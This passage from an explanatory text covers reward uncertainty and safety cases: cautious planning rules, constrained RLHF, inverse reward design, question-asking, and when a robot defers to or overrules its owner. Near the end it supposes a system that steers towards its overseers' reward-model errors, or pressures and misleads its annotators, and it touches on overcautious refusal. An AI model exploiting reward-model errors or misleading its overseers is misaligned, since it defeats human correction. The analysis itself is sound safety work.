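The best cut-off σ is the value at risk, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it. With a finite sample of rewards and known transition probabilities, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous worlds with unknown transition probabilities.

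In one test, a factory could replace parts in an ageing machine or do nothing. Doing nothing was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The policy never replaced anything with λ at 1, but with λ at 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values reduced the expected return slightly and greatly improved returns in the worst outcomes.

A second test showed that a cautious policy's behavior depends on what its return is compared with. The learner saw one demonstrator cross a grid without entering any red squares. With λ at 0, the policy still took a short cut through a red square, because white squares might be penalized too and the short cut crossed fewer of them. When Brown and colleagues instead measured return relative to the demonstrator's, the cautious policy avoided the red squares. They state that their method doesn't guarantee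 safety.

Another approach penalises uncertainty directly by maximising

E[J_r(π)] − c · Var[J_r(π)].

If every θ from 2.1 to 4.0 is equally likely, the direct route has a variance of 1.9²/12, or about 0.30, and the detour has none. The table compares the rules under this assumption.

| Rule | Takes detours shorter than | Most it can waste per close pass if θ is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 4.0 min | 1.0 min |
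| Smallest largest regret | 3.05 min | 0.05 min |
| Highest expected return | 3.05 min | 0.05 min |
| Half average, half worst 5% | 3.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Variance penalty, c = 1 | 3.35 min | 0.35 min |
| Variance penalty, c = 100 | 33.1 min | 30.1 min |

Caution helps if θ is high. At a θ of 4.0, the midpoint rule can lose almost a minute by refusing a detour, while the worst-case rule loses nothing. The caution in the last row has no such justification. The robot would spend half an hour avoiding a close pass that is as bad as at most 4 minutes of delay under every plausible reward, just because the detour's penalty is known exactly.

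### Limits that the policy must respect

Designers may prefer to set a limit on harm instead of trading it against speed. A limit that must hold with high probability has the form

maximise J_r(π) subject to P(harm of π ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability comes from the posterior. Suppose the owner wants the fastest round on which the close passes do no more than 10 minutes' worth of harm in total. Two passes do at most 8. Three passes do 9.15 on average, which is within the limit, but exceed it whenever θ is above 3.33, which has a probability of 35 per cent. A limit that must hold with 95 per cent probability therefore allows two passes, while a limit on the average allows three. The extra caution makes the round slower, and if the limit is too strict, no policy may satisfy it.

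Methods for language models tend to limit the average. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise expected helpfulness while keeping expected harmlessness at or above b. Earlier work by Dai and colleagues fitted one model of helpfulness and another of harm. The new algorithms fit neither and estimate how to improve the policy directly from people's answers. They work on the combined score

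helpfulness + price × (harmlessness − b).

The algorithm improves the policy using the current penalty weight, then raises the weight if the policy fails to meet the limit and lowers it if the policy meets the limit with a margin.

People compare two conversations for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and also judge whether a single conversation is harmless enough. They need to make this separate judgement because comparisons cannot identify the absolute level at which a limit is set. The paper proves that its algorithms approach the best policy within the limit, using a number of questions that grows only polynomially as the required accuracy rises. The proof assumes that the probability of each answer follows a known curve and that some policy satisfies the limit with a margin. If annotators consistently overlook one kind of harm, the policy may satisfy the limit according to their answers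 but violate it in practice. An average can also hide rare disasters. If 999 conversations in 1,000 are perfectly harmless and one gets the worst possible score, average harmlessness is still 99.9 per cent of the maximum.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A cautious rule helps only if the learner is uncertain about the right things. When designers write a reward by hand, they may leave out something they never thought of, and a robot that takes the reward literally has no uncertainty about it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as an observation about the true one. They assume that

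P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true return, in the training environment, of a robot that follows the written reward).

Suppose the delivery robot's designers had only streets without gardens in mind. Any garden penalty would have led to the same behaviour on those streets, so the lack of a penalty is not evidence that crossing gardens is harmless. Every possible penalty keeps its prior probability.

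"Inverse Reward Design" used simulated grids to compare a robot that took the written reward literally with a cautious robot that planned for the worst of a sample of plausible rewards. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map also had 5 per cent lava, which the written reward did not mention. The literal robot often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it, even with only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained on the other terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference problem, because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with rewards that were linear in the raw readings.

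The worst-case rule worked better when the robot looked for the worst reward separately at each step instead of once for the whole path. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, since a different reward can be the worst at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this pessimism helped because they had only a sample of rewards. A single sampled reward seldom penalises every dangerous terrain, but each dangerous terrain probably has at least one sampled reward that penalises it.

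A worst-case rule needs a reference point. Adding a constant to a reward does not change its best policy, but adding different constants to the rewards in the set can change which option has the best worst case. If the detour always scores zero, the direct route scores x − θ, which is at worst x − 4.0, so the robot takes any detour shorter than 4.0 minutes. If the direct route always scores zero, the detour scores θ − x, which is at worst 2.1 − x, so the robot refuses any detour longer than 2.1 minutes. For detours between 2.1 and 4.0 minutes, the decision depends on the choice of zero. Minimising the largest regret avoids this because regret compares policies under the same reward, so the constants cancel. In the lava experiments, the best reference was the robot's average behaviour in training, probably because the test maps were very similar to the training map.

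The disadvantage of this caution is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They expected that asking the designer questions would solve this problem.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) developed such questions. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid a night flight, but she forgets to mention night flights because the best flight in her test set is a daytime one. The learner then asks her to choose between two reward functions, neither of which would buy the best flight. One would buy a $6 night flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. When she chooses the second, the learner finds out that she prefers to avoid night flights.

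In simulations with a million candidate rewards, a learner that chose questions by information gain did much better on new tasks than one that asked random questions or used a single written reward. In a smaller test, after as few as five answers, a learner that asked random questions with only a few options did better than one that used the single written reward. The simulated designers' answers exactly matched the learner's model of how humans answer.

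In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) asked each question in several environments and added cautious planning. On 12 × 12 grids, the learner found the true reward after 10 to 30 answers. With a single environment, it took about 50 answers to get close to the best policy and never identified the reward completely. This agrees with Amin and Singh's finding that varying the environment removes ambiguity.

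The results for cautious planning were less favourable. A variance penalty with c = 1 worked best of the four versions, and the plans it chose had more predictable rewards than those of an ordinary planner that maximised the average. But while the learner was still uncertain, the cautious planner earned much less true reward and often stayed close to its starting point. It caught up only when the ordinary planner had also become optimal. Since the comparison used average reward, it does not show whether caution would have prevented a rare disaster. The simulated answers again came from a program that knew the true reward.

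### When another question is worth its cost

Asking can be better than caution if the answer might change what the robot does. The value of a question is the expected return when the robot chooses after hearing the answer, minus the expected return when it chooses now:

value = E over answers y of [max over π of E(J_r(π) | y)] − max over π of E(J_r(π)).

The robot should ask its owner a question if the value of the answer each time it is used, multiplied by the number of times the robot will use it, exceeds the value of the time the owner spends answering.

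Suppose a street has a 3-minute detour, every θ from 2.1 to 4.0 is equally likely, and a minute of delay feels like exactly a minute and a half to the owner. The average θ is 3.05, so the robot would take the detour. It first asks the owner about a 2-minute detour, which feels like 3 minutes. A yes, which has a probability of 51 per cent, raises the average to 3.19, and the robot still takes the detour. A no lowers the average to 2.90, so the robot takes the direct route and expects to save 0.10 minutes per pass. The question is worth about 0.49 × 0.10 = 0.05 minutes, or 3 seconds, per close pass. If answering takes the owner 10 seconds, the robot should ask only if it expects to use the answer at least four times.

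Knowing θ exactly would save 0.21 minutes per pass on this street, so no number of questions can save more than that. For the 2.6-minute detour, knowing θ exactly would save only 0.07 minutes. A single answer would save nothing there, because the average θ stays above 2.6 after any one refusal. Several refusals in a row could still change the decision, so a robot that looks only one question ahead may stop asking too soon.

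A learner with a confidence set but no posterior can use a simpler test, following Lazzati and Metelli. It acts alone if its largest possible regret is below a tolerance and otherwise collects more data. With a tolerance of half a minute, the robot acts alone on detours of up to 2.6 minutes or at least 3.5 minutes, and asks about those in between. Because the distortion is still uncertain, further questions about deliveries can at best narrow the interval to between 2.8 and 3.2 minutes. The largest regret would then be 0.2 minutes, which is within the tolerance.

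All these calculations fail if the set or posterior is overconfident. With the uncorrected interval of 1.5 to 2.5, refusing the 2.6-minute detour is the better choice under every candidate θ. The robot calculates that no answer would change its decision, so it wrongly refuses the detour without asking.

### When to let the person decide

Instead of asking a question to improve its estimate, the robot can let the owner decide. This makes sense if

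expected regret of the robot's choice > expected regret of the owner's choice + cost of the owner's time.

The owner may be wrong too. An owner with a distorted sense of time feels the 2.6-minute detour as 3.9 minutes and usually refuses it. If the true θ is 3, refusing loses 0.4 minutes, while the robot, using its corrected estimate, takes the detour and loses nothing. But if the owner simply finds waiting that unpleasant, the true θ is 2, the owner is right to refuse, and the robot loses 0.6 minutes by taking the detour.

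Let p be the probability that the correction is right. If we ignore the owner's random errors, the expected regret is 0.6(1 − p) for the robot's choice and 0.4p for the owner's. The robot should overrule the owner only if p is above 0.6, or above a slightly lower threshold if consulting the owner takes time. The robot cannot infer p from the owner's choices, because p depends on a judgement about whether felt time counts as an error. Deferring protects the owner from a mistaken correction but preserves any bias that the correction would have removed.

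Waiting for instructions can be an unsafe default. Brown and colleagues give the example of an overcautious self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. A car that stops mid-merge to ask its passenger for instructions may be in more danger than one that follows an uncertain estimate.

### What a bound adds to a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. A bound on reward error could support one step of such an argument, the claim that if the listed assumptions hold, the policy's regret is at most τ with probability at least 1 − ε.

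When the guarantee fails, it says nothing about the size of the loss. If a wrong choice can lose at most L, then

expected loss ≤ (1 − ε)τ + εL.

Suppose the robot acts alone only when its largest regret for any θ in its interval is at most 0.5 minutes, and the interval has a 10 per cent chance of missing the true θ. On a street with a 2.6-minute detour, the worst mistake would lose 7.4 minutes (if θ were 10), so the expected loss is at most 0.5 + 0.1 × 7.4, or about 1.2 minutes. That may be acceptable for deliveries. If a wrong choice could do harm equivalent to losing a million minutes, the second term alone would be 100,000 minutes.

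Reducing ε takes few extra answers but lowers only the sampling part of the risk. The total probability of failure is at most ε plus the probability that an assumption is wrong. If ε is one in a million and the human model has a 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong, the safety case can claim a failure probability no lower than about 1 per cent. Evidence for the human model, such as results from calibration tasks, would therefore strengthen the safety case far more than a smaller ε would.

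Failures are also correlated. If the interval misses θ, it misses on every trip, and a thousand robots that share the same learned reward make the same mistake. A 10 per cent chance of a miss is therefore different from a mistake on one trip in ten. Backup systems that rely on the same reward give no protection.

A guarantee that covers only a share of situations has a further weakness, because optimisation can favour the exceptions. For example, choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favours one that the reward model overrates. A system that could predict where its overseers' reward model is wrong could steer towards those situations every time, without having to search for them. A fault rate of one in 1,000 would then put no limit on how often the system caused harm.

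A confidence set is harder to exploit in this way because it covers every policy at once. If the true θ is between 2.1 and 4.0, the choice of route cannot move it outside that range. But the set is valid only for the features it describes, and a capable planner may find options that involve other features, as when the delivery robot cuts through front gardens. The system might also influence the data. An anytime-valid set remains valid however the learner chooses its questions, but not if the learner pressures or misleads the person who answers them. A safety case that relies on such a set has to show separately that the system cannot do either.

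### Published safety arguments in 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its summary of the guidelines lists technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, but does not mention a numerical bound on reward error.

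OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research, and that it relies heavily on security and on isolating models from the internet. These measures don't require knowing how far a learned reward is from the true one, and they can limit the damage even if the learned reward is badly wrong.

OpenAI has also proposed numerical thresholds, but for capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company wants to base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a threshold. A model with low perplexity can still have an error of any size in the reward it learned to pursue.
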